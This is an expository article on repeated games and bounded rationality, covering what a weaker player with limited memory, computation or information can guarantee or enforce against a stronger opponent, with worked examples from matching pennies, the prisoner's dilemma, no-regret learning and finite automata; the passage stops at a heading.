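# Can a boundedly rational player enforce outcomes against a more capable opponent?

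## What it means to enforce an outcome, and what makes a player weaker

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. Its standard models assume that every player has a perfect memory and unlimited time to calculate. Game theorists have also studied games in which one player has less memory, computation or knowledge than its opponent, and have worked out what that player can still bring about. An inspector is in this position at a firm that knows its own books better than the inspector does, as is a judge who hears two expert witnesses or a person who supervises a computer system that plans better than the person does. Here, "weaker" and "stronger" describe the players' memory, computation and knowledge, not their bargaining position or payoffs.

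In tic-tac-toe, a weaker player can do as well as anyone, because perfect play on both sides always ends in a draw and a short list of rules is enough for perfect play. The player completes a line if possible, and otherwise blocks the opponent's line. If there is nothing to block, the player makes a fork (two open threats at once) or stops the opponent from making one. Otherwise the player takes the centre, then a corner, then a side. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used a similar list in a 1972 program. A child who has memorised the list cannot lose, even to a machine that has examined every possible game. According to *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993), children's strategies are rule based, and they add new rules one at a time. A child who hasn't yet learned the rule about forks can still lose to a more capable opponent.

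The child may not know why the list works, because somebody else found it. Finding a strategy and carrying it out are separate abilities, and a player can have the second without the first. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) extends a result about chess to every two-player game with a finite number of stages, alternating moves and complete information. In every such game, either the first mover can force a win, the other side can force a win, or each side has a strategy that can't be beaten. So at least one side in chess has an unbeatable strategy, and it would work even for a beginner. But the theorem doesn't establish which of the three cases holds for chess, and a beginner can't play a strategy that nobody has written down.

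### The two games that serve as examples

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines a game by its players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that can come up. A pure strategy specifies one action each time, while a mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other.

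In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Matching pennies is the smallest interesting case. Two players each show one side of a coin; the row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ. (The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

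Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, describe a player who assumes the worst and picks the action whose worst case is least bad. In matching pennies this rule doesn't help the row player choose, because both actions have a worst case of −1. This is the pure maxmin, the most a player can guarantee without randomising. If the row player instead shows heads with probability p, its average payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. One of these is negative unless p is one half, when both are 0. So 0 is the value of the game, the average that each side can hold the other to by randomising optimally. For a player who fears that the opponent can predict its choice, tossing a fair coin therefore raises the guaranteed payoff from −1 to an average of 0.

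General-sum games are all the rest, in which both players can gain or lose together. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, with C for cooperating and D for refusing to. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, works with these payoffs:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

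D gives a player more whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who each make their best reply therefore get 1 each, although they could both have got 3.

In a repeated game, the same two players meet again and again, and each sees what the other did after every round and can base its next action on the whole history. Players in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) care about their long-run average payoff, which is the total payoff through round t divided by t, as t grows without limit. Any finite number of bad rounds leaves this average unchanged, a generous assumption that many results on repeated games rely on. Repetition also greatly increases the number of strategies. Neyman estimates that writing out the number of pure strategies for a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the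 books in the world. Nobody searches a set that large, so limits on the players start to matter even in a game with a two-by-two table.

### Three grades of enforcement

To say that a player "can enforce" an outcome may mean any of three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

A guarantee is a payoff that a player secures whatever the opponent does, so it requires no assumptions about the opponent's ability or motives. Examples are the child's draw, an average of 0 in matching pennies, and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, which a player secures by always playing D. Guarantees tend to be low, however. No strategy guarantees more than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, repeated or not, because the opponent can always play D too.

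Enforcement by incentive can secure a higher payoff. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) includes the "grim" strategy among its examples. Grim plays C until the other player plays D, then plays D forever. An opponent that always cooperates with grim averages 3. An opponent that plays D gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round, so its long-run average is at most 1. The opponent's best reply is therefore to cooperate, which gives the grim player 3. If the opponent never cooperates, the grim player loses the first round and then gets 1 forever, so it still gets its guaranteed long-run average of 1.

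But the extra 2 points depend on an opponent that wants the payoffs in the table, can work out its best reply, and knows that it faces grim before it starts experimenting. An opponent that tries D once out of curiosity loses the 3 for both players, even if it is cleverer than the grim player.

The weakest sense of "enforce" is that the outcome is one equilibrium among several. Two grim players form an equilibrium at 3 apiece, and two players who always play D form another at 1 apiece. Rubinstein notes that any weighted average of the four payoff pairs that gives both players at least 1 is the long-run result of some equilibrium. For example, the players could repeat a cycle of three rounds in which both cooperate once and the stronger player plays D against C twice. The stronger player then averages (3 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3⅔, and the weaker player averages 1. If each player would respond to any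 departure from the cycle by playing D forever, neither can do better by departing. With the roles swapped, the weaker player gets the 3⅔. A proof that *some* equilibrium is good for the weaker player therefore shows very little about what that player will get, since another equilibrium may leave it with only the 1 it can guarantee itself.

Mutual cooperation under the grim strategy can belong to either of these last two grades. If the opponent treats the grim strategy as fixed and replies to it, the weaker player has enforced a payoff of 3 by incentive. If both players are still free to choose their strategies, 3 is only one of the payoffs they might settle on.

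### Three ways to be weaker

In 1955 Herbert Simon called for a theory of choice that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Game theorists took about three decades to turn the idea into theorems. Abraham Neyman used bounds on complexity in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), and Rubinstein's 1986 paper credits Robert Aumann with suggesting finite automata for repeated games. Neyman's bounds make cooperation possible in a game of finite length, while the players' preference for smaller machines in Rubinstein's model rules it out in an endless one. So we can predict little from knowing that a player is bounded unless we also know what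 the bound applies to.

**Memory.** Limited memory is usually modeled with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. An output function assigns an action to each state, and a transition function gives the next state from the current one and the opponent's last action. The machine's size is its number of states. Grim needs two states, a friendly one that outputs C and a punishment one that outputs D and has no exit. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) explains that the model is appealing because finite automata represent exactly the strategies with finite memory. The model also makes long-run average payoffs easy to compute. Two machines with m and n states have only m × n joint states, so play must eventually repeat one and then cycle, and the long-run average is the average over that cycle.

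*Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) names bounded recall as the other common model, in which a player's action can depend only on the last few rounds. A difference of one round of recall can decide the outcome. Rubinstein discusses a seller who repeats a cycle of sixteen prices, each of them 5 or 1: four 5s, a single 1, two 5s, two 1s, then 5, 1, 5, and four 1s. Every run of four prices occurs exactly once in the cycle, so a buyer who goes by the last four can always predict the next one. After any run of three, 5 and 1 are equally likely, so a buyer who goes by the last three can only guess. If 5 is heads and 1 is tails, a player who repeats this sequence in matching pennies averages 0 against an opponent who goes by the last three coins, but loses every round to one who goes by the last four.

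Limits on memory restrict only which strategies a player can carry out. Rubinstein says in the 1986 paper that he accounts for the difficulty of operating a rule but not the difficulty of computing the best one. A small machine in his model may therefore be very well chosen, much like the child's list.

**Computation.** A player may have a complete record of the game and still be unable to work out how to use it. Suppose one player writes down a large whole number and the other wins by factoring it. In classical game theory the second player always wins, because a strategy that outputs the right factors exists. In practice the number may be far too long for any computer to factor in the time available. The standard model of a player with limited computation is a polynomial-time machine, a computer whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For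 example, doubling the length may multiply the number of steps by four or eight.

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) also includes a factoring game, with a softer limit on computation. Players' payoffs are discounted the longer they take, at a rate that can be read as a measure of patience or of computational power. As one would expect, when one side always has more power, there are equilibria in which that side wins.

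**Information.** A player with ample memory and a fast computer may still not see what the other is doing. This problem doesn't arise in Neyman's model, where each player learns the others' actions after every stage. Other models add noise or hide some of the actions. Noise alone seriously harms grim. If the grim player misreads a C as a D in one round out of a hundred, it starts punishing an opponent that always cooperates after a hundred rounds on average, and it never stops. More memory helps somewhat, because the player can wait for a pattern before it punishes, but it doesn't help against an action that leaves no trace. Similarly, if one square of the board is covered, the rule about blocking fails for the child with the list, however well the child has learned it.

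None of these limits alone determines which player does better. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet show that a player restricted to certain automata can "blackmail" an unboundedly rational opponent in some repeated games. In a zero-sum game, however, that opponent can limit any finite automaton to its maxmin payoff.

### What each side can observe, and who can bind itself

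Two questions therefore belong with every result about a weaker player: what can each side observe, and who can bind itself? A commitment is a strategy that a player has bound itself to and cannot revise after seeing the opponent's move. In matching pennies a visible commitment to heads is a disaster, since the opponent shows tails and the payoff is −1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma a visible commitment to grim is worth 3, and if the opponent cannot see it the player is back to hoping that nobody experiments. (What a player gets by committing first, when the opponent sees the commitment and makes its best reply, is its leader payoff, or Stackelberg payoff.)

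The stronger player can also commit to a rule. Suppose it commits first to a harsher one, under which it plays D three times and C twice in every block of five rounds, but switches to D forever if the weaker player ever plays D. The weaker player's best reply is to always play C, which gives it an average of 1.2, compared with at most 1 otherwise. The stronger player then averages 3.6. This rule takes little intelligence to follow. An automaton with six states can run it, using five for the block and one for the punishment, and a weaker player that had committed to it first could have averaged 3.6 instead.

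## Guaranteeing a payoff without out-thinking the opponent

A harsh rule like the one in the last example works because both players have something to lose from a breakdown. In a zero-sum game no outcome is bad for both, so the weaker player mainly needs to know how low the stronger one can push its payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, answers this for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The most that one player can guarantee itself by randomising equals the least that the other can hold it to, and this amount is called the value of the game.

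### Keeping the draw secret

In ordinary matching pennies the right mix is easy to guess, because the game treats heads and tails alike. Changing the stakes makes it harder:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 3, −3 | −2, 2 |
| **Row shows tails** | −2, 2 | 1, −1 |

This game favors the column player, even though the row player's two wins add up to 4 and so do its two losses. If the row player shows heads with probability p, it averages 5p − 2 against heads and 1 − 3p against tails. With a fair coin, it averages ½ against heads but −½ against tails, so an opponent who knows about the coin will always show tails. At p = 3/8, both averages are −1/8, and knowing p doesn't help the opponent because both of its actions do equally well. The column player can likewise hold the row player to −1/8 by showing heads 3/8 of the time. The value of the game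 is therefore −1/8, which the row player can guarantee on average, though it would do better not to play.

In *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games*, Feldman points out that a linear program can find the optimal mix in polynomial time if the whole payoff table is written out. Feldman also considers what happens when the opponent learns something about the random draw itself. Suppose the weaker player hides a coin in one of 100 boxes and wins unless the opponent opens the right box on its only try. Hiding the coin at random wins 99 times in 100, even if the opponent knows the method. One truthful yes-or-no answer about the actual box (is its number above 50?) reduces this to 98 in 100. Two answers reduce it to 96, and seven are enough to identify the box.

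Feldman reports that leaked bits have roughly the same effect in every game with payoffs of 0 and 1 and a value near 1. If the value is 1 − ε, the weaker player keeps at least 1 − 2ᵇε after b bits leak, as long as 2ᵇ is much smaller than 1/ε. Once 2ᵇ is much larger than 1/ε, the payoff falls almost to zero. When the value q is well below 1, one leaked bit lets the opponent force the payoff down to q² or less.

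Past choices can leak information too. *The IMP game* (2016) notes that in repeated matching pennies, each new choice must be independent of all the earlier ones. Otherwise an opponent with a long enough memory can predict the next choice, as the buyer facing the cycle of sixteen prices could.

### Learning what to play

Often the weaker player has no payoff table to put into a linear program, but it can still get close to the game's value by adjusting its mix of actions as it plays. The usual measure of success is regret, which is the average payoff of the single action that would have done best over the whole run, minus the average payoff the player got.

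*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every rule without randomness fails against an adversary. This includes "follow the leader", which plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. The adversary works out the rule's next action and makes that action pay 0 and all the others pay 1. The player earns nothing, although some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds.

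Exploiting a predictable player doesn't take much knowledge. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) consider a player who knows the payoffs of a symmetric zero-sum game and always makes the best reply to its opponent's previous action. The opponent doesn't know the payoffs and never observes them. It plays each action once and learns from the replies what beats each one. If there are n actions, each of which beats at least one other and loses to at least one other, the uninformed opponent wins every round after the first n + 1. In rock-paper-scissors, it wins every round from the fifth onward.

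The multiplicative weights algorithm (also called exponential weights, or Hedge) randomises instead:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, look at what every action would have paid.
4. Multiply each weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power u/h, where u is what that action would have paid, h is the highest possible payoff and ε is a small number called the learning rate. Return to step 2.

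With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 and 1, an action's weight doubles whenever it would have won. If the opponent in matching pennies keeps showing heads, the row player's probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. A player who learns this fast is also easy to manipulate. A smaller ε makes the player's strategy change more slowly and steadily.

For k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, the best compromise is a learning rate of ε = √(ln k / n), which gives an expected regret per round of at most 2h√(ln k / n). With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the learning rate is about 0.015 and the bound is about 0.03. The expected regret over the whole run is then at most about 300 points, while the best fixed action could have earned up to 10,000. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. With 10,000 rounds, increasing the number of actions from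 10 to 1,000 raises the bound only to about 0.053.

Low regret guarantees an expected payoff close to the value of the game. However cleverly the opponent plays, its actions have certain frequencies over the whole run, and against any frequencies at least one fixed action earns at least the value on average. So a player whose expected regret is at most 0.03 averages at least the value minus 0.03, in expectation. The player doesn't need to know the value or anything about how the opponent thinks.

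Step 3 requires a lot of information, because the player has to see the payoffs of the actions it didn't take. If it sees only its own payoff, it can occasionally try actions at random and divide each payoff it observes by the probability with which it chose that action. Dividing gives rarely chosen actions more weight, which corrects for how rarely they are observed. Hartline quotes a bound of 2.63h√(k ln k / n) for this version, or about 0.13 in the example with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds.

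### Copying an opponent who knows the game

*Playing Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz, 2010) studies a weaker player who doesn't observe even that payoff. This player sees the opponent's actions but doesn't know the game's payoffs and never learns who won, while the opponent knows the payoffs perfectly. The game must be symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and swapping roles swaps the payoffs. A symmetric zero-sum game has a value of 0, so the weaker player aims to draw on average.

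Copying the opponent is the natural approach, but it has to be done carefully. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always repeats the opponent's last action can lose every round, since the opponent only has to play whatever beats its own previous action. Copying the overall frequencies of the opponent's actions can also fail badly.

The copycat algorithm is instead designed to make every pair of actions come up about as often as its mirror image. Whatever the copycat lost by playing rock against paper, it wins back by playing paper against rock, and it doesn't need to be told which of the two was the loss. In each round, it computes an optimal mix of actions for an imaginary game and uses that mix in the real one. The imaginary payoff for playing i against j is the number of times that j against i has come up so far, minus the number of times that i against j has. For example, if the copycat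 played rock against paper in the first round, the imaginary payoff is now 1 for paper against rock, −1 for rock against paper and 0 for everything else, so the optimal play is to avoid rock.

The proof relies on the imaginary game also being symmetric and zero-sum, so the copycat's expected payoff in it is never below 0, whatever the opponent does. This keeps the sum of the squared imbalances from growing by more than 2 per round on average. The imbalances therefore grow no faster than √T over T rounds, and shrink toward zero as a share of T. With n actions, the copycat's expected average payoff is at least −n/√(2T) times the largest payoff in the table. For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, that is about −0.07. The bound for multiplicative weights in the same game is −0.06 (twice the earlier figure in size, because the payoffs now span 2 points). Judging by the two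 bounds, a player who never sees a payoff does only slightly worse.

In symmetric games that aren't zero-sum, the copycat gets nearly the same payoff as its opponent, but that payoff may be low. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent always defects, both players get about 1.

Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, extend the result to games whose state changes depending on what the players do. The weaker player runs a separate copycat in each state and can ignore how one state leads to another, provided the game is symmetric within every state. The bound on the total shortfall over T plays is proportional to n√(T|S|H), where |S| is the number of states and H is the length of one play, and they prove a matching lower bound. But the bound is useless in a game like chess, where |S| is enormous and players soon reach positions that neither has met before.

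An amateur playing chess against two grandmasters at once can guarantee one point out of two, without understanding the moves, by making the grandmasters play each other. The amateur takes Black against one and White against the other, and waits for the first grandmaster to move. The amateur plays that move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply onto the first board, and continues this way until the games end. If one grandmaster beats the other, the amateur has one win and one loss. If they draw, the amateur has two draws.

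Relaying moves between two grandmasters fixes only the amateur's total score across the two games, so it doesn't help an amateur who needs to win a particular one. The amateur must also play opposite colours on the two boards and be free to wait for each move. The method doesn't work against a single grandmaster, because there is nobody to relay moves from. A judge who sets two strong debaters against each other also uses one expert's skill against another's, but has to decide who won.

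### When simple imitation is hard to beat

An even simpler rule, "imitate the best", works in many games where the players can see each other's payoffs. It copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round and otherwise repeats its own. In an experiment by Duersch, Kolb, Oechssler and Schipper, people played a market game against computers running various learning rules, and on average they easily beat every rule except this one. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, then asked how badly the rule could do against the toughest opponent they could think of, one who never makes a mistake, knows exactly what the imitator will do and cares only about the gap between the two players' payoffs.

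In many games even this opponent can't get far ahead. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and an imitator who starts with C. The opponent can play D and finish the first round 4 points ahead. The imitator then switches to D, and the opponent never gains another point on it. The same thing happens in every symmetric game with two actions: if the first action beats the second, the second can't also beat the first, so the opponent can get ahead at most once. Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable" when the total gap over an endless game never exceeds the largest possible gap from one round. They prove this for, among others:

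- two firms that choose how much to produce, with linear demand,
- contributions to a public good,
- two players who draw on a shared resource,
- a standard model of an arms race.

Imitation fails in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who faces rock plays paper, then scissors against the copied paper, then rock against the copied scissors, and so wins every round. Duersch and colleagues show that, in finite symmetric games, the opponent's lead over an imitator can grow without limit exactly when the game has a set of actions in which every action is beaten by another in the set, meaning that it earns less than the other in that round. The copycat algorithm avoids this failure because it randomises.

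A player that hardly ever falls behind can still do badly. The imitator in the prisoner's dilemma loses only 4 points to its opponent, but then both get 1 point per round when they could have had 3. That result is good enough for a weaker player that wants to be no worse off than its opponent, but not for one that wants a high payoff.

### How an opponent can steer a learner

Outside zero-sum games, low regret still protects the learner's guaranteed payoff, but it can let the opponent take a lot. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an "optimiser" who knows that the other player is a no-regret learner, one whose average regret goes to zero as the game gets longer. It proves that the optimiser can always get very nearly its leader payoff or more, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mix of the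 others). The optimiser simply repeats its leader strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best, and waits for the learner to find that reply. A weaker player who knows the payoffs can therefore do this to a stronger learner without any way to bind itself to the strategy.

Sometimes the optimiser can get more than that. The following game is adapted from theirs, with the optimiser's payoff first:

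| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's leader payoff is 0. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. With any other mix, the optimiser can't average more than 0. Now suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far.

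The optimiser plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds. Over those rounds, Left builds up a total of 500 points for the learner, while Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −5,000. Then the optimiser switches to Bottom. Left's total falls to 0 within 500 rounds and the learner moves to Right, which gives the optimiser 2 points per round. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total is so low that it only catches up in the last round. The optimiser collects 9,000 points, or 0.9 per round. A player using multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities more gradually, which reduces the optimiser's gain in a run of this length but doesn't eliminate it.

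The learner earns a total of 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole run. It also gets its guaranteed payoff, which is 0. But Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 4,500 rounds in which it played Right.

Swap regret counts this kind of miss. For each action, it measures how much better some other action would have done in just the rounds where the learner played that action. Deng and colleagues show that, in the long run, an optimiser can't get more than its leader payoff per round against a learner whose swap regret goes to zero. The same cap holds for any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. A learner can get low swap regret by running one copy of multiplicative weights for each action and combining their outputs. Hartline's bound for this method is 2h√(k ln k / n), or about 0.1 with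 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, roughly three times the bound for ordinary regret.

Swap regret may have to be very small before it keeps the optimiser near its leader payoff. In an example from Hartline, one of the learner's actions gives the optimiser 1 and the learner 0, while the other gives the optimiser 0 and the learner a tiny amount. If that amount is 0.01, a learner with a regret of only 0.005 can give the optimiser ½ per round more than its leader payoff.

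These results change when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser facing two no-regret learners gets less than its leader payoff, when that payoff is calculated by assuming that the learners settle on a Nash equilibrium in reply to its strategy. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider the risk to the learners, using the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them. The owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each of them has no swap regret. The sellers can prevent this without sharing random numbers, but the algorithms that do it compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues show that no fast method exists for games in general, unless randomised algorithms can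 compute Nash equilibria quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. So weak players may not have enough computing power to protect themselves as a group, even though a single one does.

### Fatal mistakes, computing power and head starts

All of these regret bounds assume that an action affects only the round in which the player takes it, so they offer little protection when one bad choice can end the game. Suppose the earlier player, with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, has one action that pays 0 and nine that pay 1. Multiplicative weights, with the learning rate given above, will choose the bad action about seven times before its weight becomes negligible, which loses only seven points out of 10,000. But if the bad action is fatal the first time, the player has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving. Counting the disaster as a huge loss doesn't help, because the bound is proportional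 to the range of payoffs. A range of 10,000 turns a regret of 0.03 per round into 300. The player therefore needs to know beforehand which actions it must never try.

Randomising also fails when winning depends directly on computing power. In the Largest Integer game, each player names a whole number and the larger number wins the pot. The minimax theorem doesn't apply, because the number of actions is infinite. Whatever probability distribution the weaker player uses, an opponent who knows it can name a number that beats 99% of the draws. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* models payoffs that shrink the longer a player computes. The game does have an equilibrium in that model, but both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that the pot becomes worthless to them.

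A slow player can do better in the factoring game from the same work. Suppose, as the model allows, that Alice, who picks the number, has a computer that does a million operations per second, while Bob, who must factor it, has one that does a trillion. If Alice can quickly generate numbers that are hard to factor on average, there is an equilibrium in which she has a winning strategy. If factoring is easy on average, Bob always wins. Alice's chances depend on how much harder her problem is to solve than to set, and randomising can't help her if the difference is too small.

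A head start can also make up for a lack of skill. The theorem that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw holds from any position, not just the starting one. With a king and queen against a lone king, a beginner who has practised the standard checkmate will beat the strongest engine, because the position is won and the method is short enough to learn. Piece odds, in which the stronger player starts without a piece such as a knight or queen, move the weaker player toward such a position but don't supply the method. The weaker player still has to get through a long middlegame against an opponent who sees more, and can lose the extra piece before reaching an ending that it knows how to win.

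## A finite machine against an unlimited opponent

The guarantees in matching pennies came from players who toss a new coin in every round. The usual kind of finite automaton can't do this, because it plays the same action whenever it is in the same state. Its owner can randomise only once, by choosing the automaton at random before the game begins, and an opponent who watches for long enough may find out which one was chosen. This does serious harm in a zero-sum game, where an unlimited opponent eventually reduces the machine's payoff to its pure maxmin. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a five-state machine can get 3.5 points per round against the same opponent, who gets 1.5 by playing its best reply.

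### How much larger the opponent's machine has to be

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, considers a zero-sum game in which one player is limited to machines with up to n states, and asks how many states the opponent needs to profit from this limit. An opponent with exponentially more states can hold the n-state player to its pure maxmin. In matching pennies, the smaller machine then loses every round from some point on. In the earlier game with changed stakes, the row player's long-run average falls from −1/8 to −2.

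The opponent gets there by identifying the machine:

1. List every machine with n states.
2. Assume that the weaker player is using the first machine on the list, and play the best reply to each action that this machine would take.
3. If the weaker player does something else, cross the machine off. Move on to the next one that fits everything seen so far, work out which state it would be in by now, and continue from there.

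The true machine is on the list, so the opponent guesses wrong only a finite number of times. A wrong guess that is never contradicted does no harm, because the opponent still predicts every action correctly.

The size of the opponent's machine follows from the length of the list. If the weaker player has k actions and the opponent has h, there are n possible starting states, kⁿ ways to assign actions to states and nⁿʰ ways to fill in the transitions. The opponent needs n states of its own to follow each candidate, so n² · kⁿ · nⁿʰ states are enough. In matching pennies, where k and h are both 2, the numbers are:

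| States of the weaker player's machine | Machines on the list | States that are enough for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 256 |
| 3 | 17,496 | 52,488 |
| 5 | 1,562,500,000 | 7,812,500,000 |

Much of this is unnecessary, as *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* points out, because an opponent who keeps winning doesn't need to know what the machine does after the opponent loses. It only needs the sequence of actions that the machine produces during an unbroken run of losses, and five-state machines can produce at most 320 such sequences. But an opponent that knows only these sequences can't tell which state the machine is in after a wrong guess. The proof handles this by including many copies of each sequence in random order and showing that at least one order beats every n-state machine. The opponent then needs 2ⁿ states times a polynomial in n. For n = 5, the steps of the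 proof give about 1.4 million states instead of 7.8 billion. No construction can get much below 2ⁿ states when n is large, so the exponential advantage is necessary.

With less than that, the opponent gains almost nothing. Ben-Porath's main theorem shows that the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round as n grows, provided the logarithm of the opponent's size becomes negligible compared with n. This condition holds when the opponent's size is n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other polynomial in n.

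In the defence behind this theorem, the weaker player in matching pennies tosses n coins before the game, writes down the results and plays them in order, over and over, ignoring the opponent's moves. This takes n states, one for each toss.

Suppose there are 10,000 coins and the opponent has a million states. At the start of each pass through the coins, the opponent's current state holds everything it remembers from earlier passes. If the opponent starts a pass in a state chosen before the coins are tossed, its guess about each coin can depend only on the coins before it, so it expects to win half the rounds. The chance that it wins 5,500 or more is below e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²², by Azuma's inequality, which Neyman uses in a short version of the proof. The chance that at least one of the million states does this well is still less than 1 in 10¹⁵. So the weaker player almost certainly loses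 less than 0.1 per round on every pass.

A machine can have exponentially more states without much memory, because b bits of memory have 2ᵇ possible states. The opponent with a million states has only about 20 bits. It would need 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, to store the whole list of 10,000 coins. Any ordinary computer is therefore exponentially larger in Ben-Porath's sense, and the list protects its owner against a computer only until the first repeat.

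### An opponent with no limit at all

In Gilboa and Samet's zero-sum result, choosing a finite automaton at random doesn't help the weaker player, because the unlimited opponent has a single strategy that reduces every finite automaton's long-run payoff to the weaker player's pure maxmin.

The opponent may not need very long to win. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, give an algorithm for matching pennies that beats every n-state machine after a number of rounds polynomial in n. The opponent plays a fixed test sequence, uses the machine's responses to guess which state it has reached, and tries to build a winning run from that state, one action at a time. Sometimes a run that won earlier now loses, although the machine responded to the test in the same way. The same responses must then have come from two different states, so the opponent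 adds the run to its test sequence to tell them apart in future. A machine with five states has only ten pairs of states to tell apart. Once a winning run is long enough, the opponent finds the cycle in it and repeats that cycle forever. If the opponent doesn't know n, it starts by assuming 2 and doubles its guess whenever the results are impossible for a machine of that size.

Neyman conjectures that, in a game of T rounds, the weaker player needs a machine with around T/log T states to last until the end. A much larger machine would get nearly the value of the game, while a much smaller one would be held to nearly its pure maxmin. For a million rounds, the threshold would be roughly 70,000 states. The formula makes sense as a rough count of information. Describing an n-state machine takes on the order of n log n bits, and a sequence of T independent coin tosses takes T bits. A machine that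 takes fewer than T bits to describe must repeat itself in some way, which gives the opponent something to learn.

*Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) studies a restricted player against an unrestricted one in games that need not be zero-sum. Neyman and Okada let the bound on the restricted player's machine grow slowly and ask which payoffs the two players can reach in equilibrium. Zero-sum play still matters because it determines how severely one player can punish the other, and no player accepts less in equilibrium than it could get while being punished.

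The machine suffers all of these losses because it is deterministic, and its small size matters little. As Neyman notes, the zero-sum problem becomes trivial if a machine may choose its action at random in each state. In matching pennies, a one-state machine that tosses a fair coin every round guarantees an average of 0 forever. A weaker player who has a coin and can keep each toss secret is therefore better off randomizing than following a fixed list.

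In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 without randomizing, using a one-state machine that always plays D. An unlimited opponent can't punish a finite machine any harder than an ordinary opponent could, so the weaker player can count on 1 and try to get more.

### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet's answer relies on connected machines, in which some sequence of the opponent's actions leads from any state to any other. A two-state machine that copies the opponent's last action is connected, but the grim machine isn't, because it never leaves its punishment state.

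An unlimited opponent can experiment freely against a connected machine, because it can always return the machine to a state it preferred, and a finite number of experiments doesn't lower its long-run average payoff. So the opponent can learn how the machine works, find the loop of states with the highest average payoff for itself, and repeat that loop forever.

The opponent may not know how many states the machine has, but it can experiment in blocks, first looking for machines with two states, then three, and so on. Between blocks it plays the best loop it has found, for long enough that the experiments take up a shrinking share of all rounds. The guess-and-check method from the zero-sum case isn't enough here, because an opponent that settles into the first loop that behaves as expected might never find a better one.

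The resulting strategy is dominant, meaning that it does at least as well against every connected machine as any other strategy would. In most repeated games, a player has no dominant strategy because the best plan depends on what the other player is doing. Here the opponent can first learn how the machine behaves without lowering its own long-run average payoff.

Having a dominant strategy makes the opponent predictable. Whatever connected machine the weaker player chooses, the opponent will end up on the loop that is best for the opponent. The weaker player can therefore predict the opponent's loop in each available machine and choose the machine whose loop gives the weaker player the highest payoff. This is the "blackmail" in Gilboa and Samet's result. The published subtitle is "The Tyranny of the Weak", and Gilboa and Samet called a 1987 working-paper version "the strength of weakness".

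The blackmail works only if the opponent can find the best loop and bothers to look for it. Otherwise, the opponent might play D every time and leave the weaker player with 1. This is much like the case of the optimiser who steered a no-regret learner, except that here the stronger player is being steered.

### A machine with five states

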